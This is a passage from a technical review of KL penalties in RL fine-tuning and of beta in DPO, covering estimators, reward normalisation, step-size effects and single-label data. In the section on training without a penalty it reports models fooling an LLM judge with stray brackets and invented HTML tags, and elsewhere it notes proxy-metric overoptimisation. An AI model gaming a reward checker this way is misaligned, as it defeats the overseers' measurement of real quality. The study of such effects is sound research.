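where 0.1 and −0.9 are the rates at which the log-probabilities of A and B change with the log-odds. This is the exact gradient of the KL divergence.

If K1 goes into the loss, the reference policy's probability is a constant and disappears on differentiation. What remains is the gradient of the log-probability of the sampled answer, whose average is

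0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−0.9) = 0.

This penalty has zero average effect on the updates, whatever the lambda or reference policy. Raising lambda from 0.05 to 1 would therefore make the updates noisier without adding any restraint. Shah and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Llama model on maths problems with this penalty, and several of the runs became unstable. The stable Qwen runs performed much like runs with no penalty.

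GRPO usually puts a different estimator, K3, in the loss:

K3 = ratio − 1 − log(ratio), where ratio = reference probability / trained probability.

K3's average is also the correct divergence, and K3 is less noisy than K1. But its gradient is, on average, the gradient of the forward divergence, KL(reference ‖ trained), computed one token at a time. In the example, this gives a push of 0.40, twice the correct size. If the model gives A a probability of 99%, the push is 0.49 instead of 0.045.

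This changes the final policy. With a 75% preference for A and lambda = 0.1, the KL-regularised optimum gave A 99.998% of the time. Balancing K3's gradient against the reward's gives A 95.7% of the time for one-token answers. The minority answer then appears about once in 23 tries instead of once in about 59,000, although the configured lambda is the same.

In Shah and colleagues' experiments, K1 in the reward outperformed K3 in the loss. At lambda = 0.05, Qwen's relative gains with K1 were 6% on maths tests and 19% on science questions outside its training domain. Llama's were 16% and 4%. Shah and colleagues attribute the gains to K1's correct gradient in the reward, but the effective strength of the penalty may also have contributed. Lower coefficients improved results with both methods, and K3 has a stronger effect on a model that has become very confident, so the same lambda doesn't make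 the two penalties equally strong.

K3 fails in other settings. When Shah and colleagues put it in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every coefficient they tried. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) studied models that refine a whole text at once instead of writing it token by token, and found K3 unstable even in the loss. K2, which is half the squared log-ratio, worked there. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) explains that K2 gives the wrong value for the divergence but the right gradient.

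### How normalisation changes lambda

Because the optimum depends on r/lambda, rescaling the reward but not the penalty changes the effective coefficient. Standard GRPO does this for every prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and keeps the penalty as a separate term in the loss.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, each group has 8 answers, and lambda is 0.04. If k answers are correct, the standard deviation of the group's rewards is sqrt(k × (8 − k)) / 8, following the formula in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026).

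| Correct answers out of 8 | Standard deviation | Reward differences multiplied by | Effective lambda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.020 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.43 | 2.3 | 0.017 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 3.0 | 0.013 |

Switching to a version of GRPO without this division makes the penalty two to three times stronger relative to the reward, even if lambda stays the same. The factor can be larger with bigger groups, and *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts it at up to 10 for groups of 64 to 128 answers.

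The division changes both the optimum and the path training takes to reach it. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that with very large groups, GRPO maximises 2 × arcsin(sqrt(p)) instead of p, where p is the pass rate. If the reference policy passes half the time and lambda = 0.5, the optimal pass rate without the division is 88%. With the division, it is 100%, because the reward's gradient is larger than the penalty's at every pass rate above 50%.

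Moving the penalty into the reward before the division causes a different problem. If all 8 answers are correct, their rewards differ only in the penalty. The division rescales these differences to a standard deviation of 1, so the penalty acts at full strength however small lambda is.

Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) deliberately use this link between reward scale and lambda in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*. They prove that training a model to succeed at least once in k attempts has the same optimum as ordinary training with a weaker KL penalty on hard prompts and a stronger one on easy prompts.

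PPO implementations have other settings that affect the KL penalty, and *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) lists several of them. Normalising only the reward model's score changes the effective lambda. "Whitening" the per-token rewards does not, because those rewards already include the penalty, so whitening scales the score and the penalty together. Some implementations replace negative log-ratios with zero. In the two-answer example, this raises the average penalty from 0.37 to 0.53 but cuts its push from 0.20 to 0.05, so the logged penalty is larger even though the restraint is only about a quarter as strong.

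*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) found that normalising and clipping rewards and advantages was one of two setups that converged. But clipping can also remove the difference in reward between two answers. If the code clips scores of 4 and 6 to a maximum of 3, both answers get the same reward and only the KL penalty distinguishes them.

Other PPO code adjusts lambda during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. The developer then chooses the target divergence directly, and training determines lambda, which often isn't saved.

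### Reasoning models trained without the penalty

Many developers now leave the penalty out when a program can check the answers. Ackermann and colleagues name the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams among those who dropped it, and the Kimi team among those who kept it for stability. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two more large projects that trained successfully without it. One of those teams argued that a reasoning model may need to move far from its starting point. The same paper calls the penalty a last-resort hedge that limits the damage from a flawed reward but doesn't repair the reward.

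Whether it is safe to leave out the KL penalty depends on the checker. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on school maths problems, once with a rule that compared answers with the correct one and once with a small language model as judge. They used lambda = 0.05 without tuning it. The table shows the percentage of test problems the models solved.

| | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
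|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |

With the rule, the smaller model scored 8 points lower when the penalty was on, and the larger one scored about the same either way. With the judge, the larger model's accuracy collapsed without the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues saw models fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The collapse comes from a single run, but it is far too large to dismiss as ordinary variation between runs.

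Shah and colleagues also found that training without a KL penalty worked best when a model learned to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs. This changed when training was asynchronous, meaning the model learned from answers written by older versions of itself. On an arithmetic puzzle, runs without a penalty became unstable, while K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss kept training steady at a lambda of only 0.005. The penalty was acting as an optimization setting, compensating for out-of-date training data. It wasn't protecting against a flawed reward or standing in for annotators' noise, because the rewards came from an exact checker.

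## What beta does in direct preference optimization

DPO has no separate KL penalty that the code could estimate incorrectly. Any constraint keeping the trained model near the reference policy acts through beta, the factor that multiplies the log-ratio gap Delta. Beta also affects training speed, so the smallest beta, which allows the most change at the optimum, can produce the least change in an actual run.

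### Why beta mixes the penalty with annotators' noise

The exact solution of the KL-regularised objective ties the reward gap to the log-ratio gap:

d = lambda × Delta.

Putting this into the Bradley-Terry probability, sigmoid(d/s), gives

P(annotator picks the chosen answer) = sigmoid(lambda × Delta / s) = sigmoid(beta × Delta), with beta = lambda/s.

The DPO loss is the negative log of this probability, and it depends on lambda and s only through their ratio, beta. A KL coefficient of 0.1 with a noise scale of 1 gives beta = 0.1, and so does a KL coefficient of 0.5 with a noise scale of 5. Both cases have the same loss and gradients, so they produce the same model.

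A large beta can therefore represent either a strong penalty or consistent annotators. Suppose 75% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B. At the population optimum, sigmoid(beta × Delta) equals 0.75, so Delta is 1.1/beta, or 11 at beta = 0.1 and 2.2 at beta = 0.5. If beta represents a penalty, the larger value keeps Delta small by penalizing changes to the model more heavily. If beta represents consistency, careful annotators who still split 75–25 must think the answers are close in quality, which justifies only a small change to the model.

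Kruzhilov points out that a sweep over beta can't separate these two explanations unless something else fixes the scale of the reward. Measuring agreement between annotators wouldn't be enough to set beta, because the developer would still have to choose lambda.

### Beta also sets the step size

Differentiating the loss with respect to Delta gives

slope = −beta × sigmoid(−beta × Delta).

Beta appears twice in the gradient. Inside the sigmoid, it sets how wide the gap must be before the loss flattens out. In front of the sigmoid, it multiplies the whole gradient, as a learning rate would. The table shows the size of the slope, which is how strongly the loss pushes Delta upwards.

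| Delta | beta = 0.01 | beta = 0.1 | beta = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0050 | 0.050 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.0048 | 0.027 | 0.00005 |
| 50 | 0.0038 | 0.0007 | almost 0 |

The push starts 100 times stronger with beta = 1 than with beta = 0.01, but by the time Delta reaches 10, it has nearly vanished with beta = 1 and barely changed with beta = 0.01.

Rafailov and colleagues include the front factor when they derive the gradient in the original DPO paper. It multiplies the entire gradient, so it can't change the balance between the gradient's parts, although Lambert describes it as controlling the balance between ordering the answers correctly and staying near the reference policy. Under plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a developer could cancel the front factor exactly by changing the learning rate. Only the beta inside the sigmoid affects where training would end up.

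The front factor doesn't depend on the logistic form of the noise. Kruzhilov shows that normally distributed errors produce it too, as does any loss that takes the negative log of a probability computed from beta × Delta. SimPO's loss also has it. IPO has the reverse problem because it replaces the log-sigmoid with a squared error around a target gap of 1/(2 × beta). Its initial slope is −1/beta, so a smaller beta produces larger steps.

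Raising beta from 0.5 to 3.0 in *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* makes the initial gradient six times larger. The last run also had four times as many epochs as the first, so under plain SGD it could have had up to 24 times as much training. This is another reason to doubt that a stronger KL constraint explains the paper's gains.

### A dead zone, a peak and a decline

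Kruzhilov combines the two effects in a simple model of where training stops. Suppose progress on a pair effectively ends once the slope shrinks to some tolerance tau, whether because noise swamps the updates, the learning rate has decayed or the run is over. Then

beta × sigmoid(−beta × Delta) = tau,

and solving for Delta gives

Delta = (1/beta) × log(beta/tau − 1).

At the start of training the slope is beta/2. If beta is below 2 × tau, the slope is already below the tolerance tau and the model does not change, which Kruzhilov calls a dead zone. Above that value, the final Delta rises with beta to a peak and then declines roughly as log(beta/tau)/beta. Setting the derivative of the final Delta with respect to beta to zero gives log v = 1 + 1/v, where v = beta/tau − 1, so v is about 3.59 and the peak is near beta = 4.6 × tau.

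The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with SGD for six epochs on 36,299 pairs from HelpSteer3. It used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. These matrices had about 33 million weights in total. The learning rate peaked at 0.0002 in every run, and beta took 14 values between 0.0005 and 0.3. The last column below applies the formula with tau = 0.00064.

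| beta | KL per token | Average Delta on held-out pairs | Delta from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 | dead zone |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 | dead zone |
| 0.002 | 0.83 | 122 | 380 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 | 429 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 | 269 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 29 | 103 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 | 21 |

Under the usual KL interpretation, a smaller beta should let the model diverge more from the reference model. The divergences of 0.83 at beta = 0.002 and 0.54 at beta = 0.01 fit this prediction, but it fails at betas below the one where divergence peaks. The divergence at beta = 0.0005 should be the largest in the table, but the model barely diverged.

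Even the first comparison depends on when training stops. The beta = 0.002 run overtook the beta = 0.01 run only after the third epoch, so a developer who stopped after two would have found that the larger beta moved the model further. The claim by He and colleagues that larger values enforce stronger updates fits a run that short, while the usual description fits a longer one.

The evidence for the front factor is very good. At the first logged step, the average gradient divided by beta was the same to within about 2% across a 20-fold range of beta, as the derivative requires. The evidence for the stopping formula is weaker, because Kruzhilov estimated tau from the same sweep that the formula is supposed to explain. The estimates from the location of the peak (0.00060) and the shape of the whole curve (0.00064) agree, but neither is an independent test. The measured gaps are also only about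 a third of the predicted ones over most of the range, and the runs in the dead zone did move a little.

Kruzhilov suggests that developers could estimate tau separately by finding the point in a single run where random variation in Delta becomes as large as its steady growth. Without such an estimate, the rule of 4.6 × tau explains why a peak exists, but developers can't use it to predict where the peak will be.

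### What changes with AdamW

Language-model developers rarely use plain SGD. AdamW divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradients plus a constant, normally 10^−8. Multiplying the loss by beta scales the gradient and the estimate equally, so beta cancels unless the gradients are so small that the constant dominates.

Kruzhilov estimates the beta at which AdamW's steps fall to half their normal size. At the start of training, this threshold was about 1.1 × 10^−5 for a 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model and 6.5 × 10^−7 for Qwen3-4B on a different dataset. Both thresholds fell as the gradients grew. The standard range for DPO, which Kruzhilov gives as 0.01 to 0.2, is roughly a thousand or more times higher. At ordinary settings, AdamW therefore removes most of beta's effect on step size, and beta acts mainly through the sigmoid.

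The AdamW runs that show the effect used extremely small values of beta. With Qwen3-4B on the UltraFeedback dataset, the model stayed near the reference policy at beta = 10^−6 and below, but clearly learned at 0.001. The estimated threshold implies initial steps about 40% smaller than normal at beta = 10^−6, which seems too little to explain why the model barely moved. One possible reason for the mismatch is that the estimate averages over all the trained weights, while the constant slows weights with small gradients much more.

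The training loss also stayed near 0.69 in those runs, but this is uninformative because at beta = 10^−6 the loss would be within 0.01 of 0.69 even if Delta had reached 10,000.

All of these experiments used LoRA on models with 4 billion parameters or fewer, so they don't show where the peak would be in a larger model or with every weight trainable. The derivative is exact for any model, but the front factor might matter more or less by the end of a run in those settings.

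### Equal losses, different models

The DPO loss depends on beta and Delta only through their product. For a given preference pair, a run with beta = 0.01 and Delta = 100 has a loss of 0.313, and so does a run with beta = 0.02 and Delta = 50, although the first has moved twice as far from the reference policy on that pair.

Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback with SGD at these two values of beta and halved the learning rate for the larger one, which kept the product of beta and the learning rate the same in both runs. The results below are averages over four seeds after six epochs.

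| | beta = 0.01 | beta = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| DPO loss on held-out pairs | 0.521 | 0.522 |
| KL per token | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| Win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 48.6% | 62.4% |
| Prompts with all instructions followed (IFEval) | 78.2% | 79.8% |

AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, here with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as judge. The two models have almost identical losses, but the one with a third of the KL divergence has a win rate 14 points higher.

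Both runs initially widen Delta at about the same rate, so the product beta × Delta grows faster in the run with the larger beta. That run's loss falls sooner and its gradient shrinks first. The losses converge because the other run keeps widening Delta until its product catches up, and by then its Delta is much wider. The losses were 0.573 and 0.566 after half an epoch and within 0.002 of each other by the end of the first epoch.

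Other pairs of runs with matched products gave similar results. With Ministral-3B, the divergence differed by a factor of six to eight while the losses stayed within 0.009 of each other. On HelpSteer3 the factor was about ten, but this comes from one seed, and the run with the larger beta had moved so little that its divergence was hard to measure. On HH-RLHF, an older and noisier dataset, the losses differed by 0.03 after one epoch and converged only near the end.

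These comparisons also suggest that beta is not just another learning rate. The two UltraFeedback runs started with equally large steps because a higher learning rate offset the smaller beta. The run with the larger beta still ended much closer to the reference policy, as the KL reading predicts.

Developers can't use validation loss to choose beta, because beta is part of the loss formula. If a model has Delta = 50 on some pair, its loss on that pair is 0.007 with beta = 0.1 and 0.47 with beta = 0.01, even though the model is the same.

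### Taking the step size out of the loss

Kruzhilov's remedy subtracts a constant from the loss and divides by beta:

centered-softplus loss = (DPO loss − log 2) / beta.

The constant log 2, or 0.69, is the loss at Delta = 0. Neither subtracting a constant nor dividing by a positive number changes which model minimises the loss, so the optimum is the same as before. The slope becomes

slope = −sigmoid(−beta × Delta),

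which starts at −1/2 for every beta. Under the same stopping rule, the final gap is (1/beta) × log((1 − tau)/tau). This falls steadily as beta rises, with no dead zone and no peak.

As beta approaches zero, the new loss approaches −Delta/2. The gradient with respect to Delta is then the same for every pair, however large Delta already is, and the loss has no lower bound. This version was the least stable in Kruzhilov's AdamW runs.

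Since the new gradient is the old one divided by beta, SGD should follow the same path under both losses if the learning rate for the new loss is multiplied by beta. In experiments, the two matched closely. On UltraFeedback, the new loss gave win rates of 49.4% and 63.4%, compared with 48.6% and 62.4% for ordinary DPO. On HelpSteer3, eight pairs of runs showed no statistically significant difference on any benchmark. These results confirm the algebra, and Kruzhilov doesn't claim that the new loss trains better models than well-tuned DPO. With AdamW at ordinary values of beta, the new loss should change the training path very little, because the optimizer already cancels most of the front factor.

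The centered loss is more useful for reading the training curves. In a three-epoch version of the UltraFeedback comparison, it finished at −17.5 for beta = 0.01 and −9.0 for beta = 0.02, which made visible a difference in distance that the ordinary loss did not show. A lower centered loss still doesn't identify the better model, since beta = 0.01 had the worse win rate in the six-epoch runs.

### Sweeps that fit the KL reading

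Other experiments found the pattern the usual reading predicts. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 models to write stories with online DPO. In online DPO, the model keeps writing new pairs of answers and is trained on a judge model's choice of the better answer in each pair, so the data change along with the model. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on Reddit votes, supplied the gold rating.

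Lowering beta from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122 Elo points, while the recorded KL divergence rose from 0.06 to 0.89. The rating didn't rise with every reduction, since a beta of 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01. The divergence figures had been smoothed before they were saved, and some came out negative, so they support the overall trend but not precise comparisons. The smallest beta tested gave the best result, so an even smaller one might have done better.

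Training at beta = 0.002 showed no sign of a dead zone, even though this value is below the peak in Kruzhilov's SGD sweep, so the location of the peak depends on the training setup. The high gold ratings don't prove that the writing was good. In another run from the same project, 94% of the best-rated model's stories opened with the same line.

An older sweep shows what can go wrong when beta is small. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had a 7-billion-parameter model produce several translations of each sentence. They used BLEURT, an automatic quality measure, to rank the translations by how well each agreed with the others, and used the rankings as preferences for DPO. BLEURT was therefore the proxy reward, and two other measures, BLEU and COMET, were outside checks.

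| beta | BLEURT | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 60.3 | 16.4 | 77.0 |
| 0.1 | 64.5 | 9.9 | 71.3 |
| 0.3 | 64.8 | 11.8 | 73.5 |
| 0.5 | 64.0 | 14.3 | 76.1 |
| 0.7 | 63.3 | 16.4 | 77.7 |
| 0.9 | 61.8 | 17.6 | 77.9 |

With a small beta, the proxy improved and the other two measures got much worse. Yang and colleagues noticed that these models repeated themselves. This looks like overoptimization by a model that has moved too far from the reference model, but that distance is only inferred because they didn't measure the KL divergence. The result also shows that a good beta transfers poorly between tasks, since 0.1 was far too small here but was the worst value in the story experiment because it was too large.

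In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) measured the divergence. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of beta and three losses (DPO, IPO and the hinge-based SLiC). A smaller beta generally led to a larger divergence. As divergence grew, the win rate, judged by GPT-4, rose up to a point and then fell.

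Their results support the KL reading in that a larger beta keeps the model closer to its reference policy, but they don't support Lambert's statement that beta sets the distance explicitly. At the same beta, the smallest model ended much further from its reference policy than the larger ones, and IPO generally ended closer than DPO. Distance also changed during training. Many runs with a small beta had their best win rate after only a quarter of an epoch, then got worse as the divergence kept growing. Stopping early could have avoided much of that decline without raising beta.

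The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also described these runs, with GPT-4's win rate in place of the gold reward. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in the square root of the divergence fitted about as well, so the exact form of the curve isn't established.

Neither the training loss nor accuracy, the share of pairs that the model ordered correctly, predicted the win rate. Kruzhilov's argument gives one reason why the loss should fail to predict it when comparing different values of beta. But Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship for accuracy either, and accuracy doesn't depend on the scale of beta, so scale can't be the full explanation. A model can order the recorded pairs well and still write poor summaries.

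Staying close to the reference policy also has risks. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well an answer's length alone predicted how much training had changed its log-probability. Length predicted more of the change in small models and in runs with a tight KL budget. The researchers suggest that a model with little room to change relies on the simplest features of the data, such as length.

The best beta also depends on which pairs are in the dataset. *β-DPO* trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on two versions of the same data. In the original version, the chosen and rejected answers were often similar, and raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced the win rate from 42% to 33%. In the other version, a weaker model had written the rejected answers, so the pairs were easy to tell apart, and raising beta tended to help. Both versions used the same human-chosen answers, so a change in annotators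 can't explain the difference. The paper therefore adjusts beta for each batch.

### When the model cannot represent the reward

DPO's derivation from rewards assumes that the language model can represent any probability distribution over answers. Real models have a limited number of weights, and changing the probability of one answer changes the probabilities of others. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO does when no setting of the weights matches the true reward.

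Each model implies a reward gap of beta × Delta for every pair of answers. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO picks the model whose implied gaps predict the annotators' choice rates most closely, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If some model can match the true reward gaps, the weights don't matter, since that model predicts every pair correctly. Otherwise, reducing the error on some pairs means increasing it on others, and the weights determine which errors remain.

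Their example has three answers, A, B and C, with rewards of 1, 2 and 0, so B is best. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The model has a single adjustable number t, and its probabilities are proportional to

e^t for A, e^(−t) for B, and 1 for C.

Raising A above C therefore always pushes B below C. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, and annotators prefer A, with a true reward gap of 1. The implied gap is beta × t, so DPO sets t to about 1/beta. At beta = 1, the model gives A 67% of the time, C 24% and B 9%. Its average reward falls from 1 to 0.85, even though the annotators behaved exactly as Bradley-Terry assumes and the data were unlimited.

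If nearly all the comparisons are between A and B instead, t is −0.5, and the model gives B 51% of the time. The two cases differ only in the mix of pairs, with the same annotators, rewards and beta.

Reinforcement learning with the true reward and lambda = 1 would avoid the mistake. Maximising the average reward minus the KL penalty over the same family of models gives t close to −1, so B appears about 67% of the time and A about 9%, almost the reverse of DPO's result. The two methods favour different answers even though s = 1 makes beta and lambda equal here.

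Tuning beta can't fix this, because t is 1/beta when the data consist of comparisons between A and C, and 1/beta is positive for every beta. A larger beta keeps the model nearer the reference policy, so the best answer loses less probability, but it still loses some. The equation beta = lambda/s converts between the coefficients of the two methods when the model can represent the optimum. When it can't, the two methods may reach different solutions.

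Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable offset to the implied reward of each answer in the dataset. The offsets can absorb the parts of the reward that the model cannot represent. Unrestricted offsets could explain all the choices and leave the model with nothing to learn, so a penalty steers them towards values that would not change the reinforcement-learning objective's solution. The proof that this recovers the right solution assumes a large beta, which keeps the model close to the reference policy.

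An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 25.4% on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, before training. After all its weights were trained on UltraFeedback, it scored 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. When it was trained on some of the MMLU-Pro questions and tested on the rest, it scored 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO.

These gains are large, but they don't show how much of DPO's weakness comes from a reward it can't represent. The offsets also change how strongly each pair affects the model during training, which might help for reasons unrelated to representation. A more direct test would keep the prompts, answers and annotators fixed and vary only how often each pair appears. If the trained model's preferences between answers reversed, as they do in the three-answer example, the model's limits would be a likely cause.

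## What happens when each pair is labelled only once

The model in Gopalan and colleagues' example failed because its single adjustable number couldn't fit the data. Language models usually have the opposite problem. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair of answers, and a model with billions of weights can fit every label, including the wrong ones.

### Why no finite reward gap is best

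Suppose 80% of annotators would pick A over B. With many labels, the reward-model loss on this pair is lowest at a reward gap of log 4, or 1.39. With one label, the recorded rate is either 0% or 100%. If the annotator picked A, the loss is 0.05 at a gap of 3 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10, and it keeps falling as the gap grows. A few more labels may not help, since five annotators would all agree 33% of the time.

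The same holds for a whole dataset. If some setting of the reward model orders every pair as labelled, doubling all its scores lowers the loss on every pair, and doubling them again lowers it further. Statisticians call such data separable. Data are not separable if repeated labels for a pair disagree or if the labels form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), because no set of scores can match all the labels. Neither can happen when each answer appears in only one pair and each pair has one label.

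*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three answers whose rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first and second 1,000 times, but the first and third only once. That single comparison has a 27% chance of favouring the third answer, and when it does, the fitted scores put the third answer infinitely far above the first.

In practice, the size of the gap depends on when training stops. Suppose A and B each have their own score, starting at zero, and gradient descent updates the scores directly. Each step widens the gap, d, by 2 × learning rate × sigmoid(−d).

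| Learning rate | Steps | Gap d | Implied preference for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 2.2 | 90% |
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 4.6 | 99% |
| 0.05 | 10,000 | 6.9 | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 6.9 | 99.9% |

Regularisation makes the best gap d finite but also determines its size. With a penalty of c × d²/2 added to the loss, the best gap is 1.6 for c = 0.1 and 3.4 for c = 0.01. These values would be the same whether 55% or 99% of annotators preferred A, as long as the one who labelled the pair picked A.

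Real reward models share weights between pairs, so they can partly recover choice rates by pooling labels from similar pairs. This works only for part of training. Zhu and colleagues trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on labels that a larger reward model had generated using the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss on test pairs began to rise after one or two epochs. A wrong choice model can't explain the rise, because the labels followed the Bradley-Terry formula by construction.

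Their remedy replaces the labels with soft ones, which move towards the model's own predictions after each epoch. The labels for pairs with little data then drift towards 50–50 before those pairs' gaps can grow. In the experiments, the test loss kept falling. But the method also relies on stopping in time, because the equations they use to analyse it have only one resting point, where every pair's gap is zero.

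### The same problem in DPO

DPO replaces the reward gap d with beta × Delta, so its loss on a single label also keeps falling as Delta grows. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) proves that if each answer appears in only one pair and has its own parameter, Delta goes to infinity for any positive beta. A larger beta changes how quickly training approaches this limit, but not the limit itself.

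The limit can also be a bad model. The loss reaches its minimum when every rejected answer's probability goes to zero and every chosen answer keeps some probability, however small. A model could therefore minimize the loss while giving nearly all its probability to answers that no annotator has seen.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, demonstrated the problem with three answers and one label for each of the three pairs. After 18,000 training steps, DPO gave all the probability to the top answer at every beta they tried. They argue that training a separate reward model gives some protection, because developers usually stop or regularise the training before the gaps between rewards get very large. The rewards then stay finite, so the KL penalty can still have an effect. DPO doesn't train a separate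 reward model, so it lacks this protection.

### Calibration of the learned gaps

A reward model is calibrated if annotators agree with it 80% of the time on pairs where it predicts 80%. DPO's prediction is sigmoid(beta × Delta). In Kruzhilov's HelpSteer3 sweep, the average gaps on held-out pairs imply the following rates.

| beta | Average Delta | beta × Delta | Implied preference at that gap |
|---|---|---|---|
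| 0.0025 | 152 | 0.38 | 59% |
| 0.01 | 75 | 0.75 | 68% |
| 0.04 | 29 | 1.2 | 76% |
| 0.3 | 12 | 3.6 | 97% |

The annotators, data and learning rate were the same in every run, so these rates can't all be right. Under Kruzhilov's stopping rule, beta × Delta equals log(beta/tau − 1), which has no term for the annotators.

Single labels can still reveal miscalibration if the model hasn't trained on them. Suppose a reward model gives one answer a 98% chance of being preferred in each of a group of held-out pairs, but the labels match its predictions in only 75% of them. The predicted log-odds are 3.9 and the observed ones are 1.1, so dividing the scores by about 3.5 would correct this group. A developer can do this before reinforcement learning, where it has the same effect as multiplying lambda by 3.5. With DPO the correction comes too late, because the gaps are already part of the language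 model's probabilities. Changing beta afterwards would change the implied rewards but not the answers the model writes.

Another approach is to record ties, for which the calibrated gap is zero. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, added near-tied pairs to DPO training for translation and summarisation. When the ties were labelled as ordinary wins, the models stayed closer to the reference policy but did worse at the task. Task performance did not drop when the loss treated these pairs as ties.

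One of Chen and colleagues' losses gives a win the probability sigmoid(d − a), where d is beta × Delta, and gives a tie whatever probability remains after wins for either answer. The win term has the same form as a margin loss, but the probabilities of the three possible labels sum to one. Chen and colleagues set a to log 3, which assumes that equally good answers tie half the time, but they didn't measure this rate. The loss for a tie label is smallest at a finite gap, but a single win label still pushes the gap to infinity.

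### IPO: a fixed target for the gap

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), changes the reward. It maximises the average probability of beating a comparison answer, minus beta times the KL divergence. This reward lies between 0 and 1, so it has a natural unit and the noise scale drops out. The training loss is

IPO loss = (Delta − 1/(2 × beta))².

With beta = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the gap Delta is 5, and widening the gap further raises the loss. If many annotators label the pair and a fraction p of them pick A, the best gap is (2p − 1)/(2 × beta). For p = 0.75 this gives 2.5, compared with 11 for DPO. For p = 0.99 it gives 4.9, compared with 46.

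In IPO, beta is therefore a KL coefficient, and the reward has known units. But a single label is still indistinguishable from unanimous agreement, so a flexible model will give every training pair a gap of 5, whether annotators would have split 55–45 or 99–1. IPO limits the damage from missing labels but doesn't recover the information they would have provided.

The target also measures change from the reference policy, so a policy can reach it and still rank the rejected answer higher. If the reference policy's log-probability for the rejected answer is 8 higher than for the chosen one, a change of 5 in the chosen answer's favour leaves the rejected answer ahead by 3. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that the target must exceed the reference policy's largest error to order every pair correctly, which in this case requires a beta below 0.0625.

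*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO, like DPO, controls only the ratio between the two answers, so it doesn't limit the model's total distance from the reference policy.

Fisch and colleagues train beta × Delta to match a different finite target, the reward gap from an explicit reward model, so the scale depends on that model's training and regularisation. Their method did about as well as earlier ones on unbiased preference data and better than DPO and IPO on biased data.

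### Conservative and robust DPO

Other remedies assume that a fraction epsilon of the labels is wrong. Conservative DPO gives the recorded label a weight of 1 − epsilon and the opposite label a weight of epsilon:

loss = −(1 − epsilon) × log sigmoid(beta × Delta) − epsilon × log sigmoid(−beta × Delta).

Its slope is zero when sigmoid(beta × Delta) = 1 − epsilon, so training on a pair stops at

Delta = log((1 − epsilon)/epsilon) / beta.

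With beta = 0.1, the gap stops growing at about 46 when epsilon = 0.01, 22 when epsilon = 0.1, and 8.5 when epsilon = 0.3. Past that point, the loss pushes the gap back down.

It is tempting to read epsilon as the annotators' error rate, but the stopping point doesn't follow from a model of flipped labels. If annotators recorded the wrong answer with probability epsilon, the chance of a label for A would be

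(1 − epsilon) × sigmoid(beta × Delta) + epsilon × sigmoid(−beta × Delta).

The negative log of this probability also keeps falling as Delta grows, but for epsilon = 0.1 it approaches 0.105 instead of zero. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) shows that the conservative loss is an upper bound on this negative log. In effect, epsilon in conservative DPO caps the model's confidence in any pair, at 90% here.

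Chowdhury and colleagues propose a loss that subtracts the opposite label's term:

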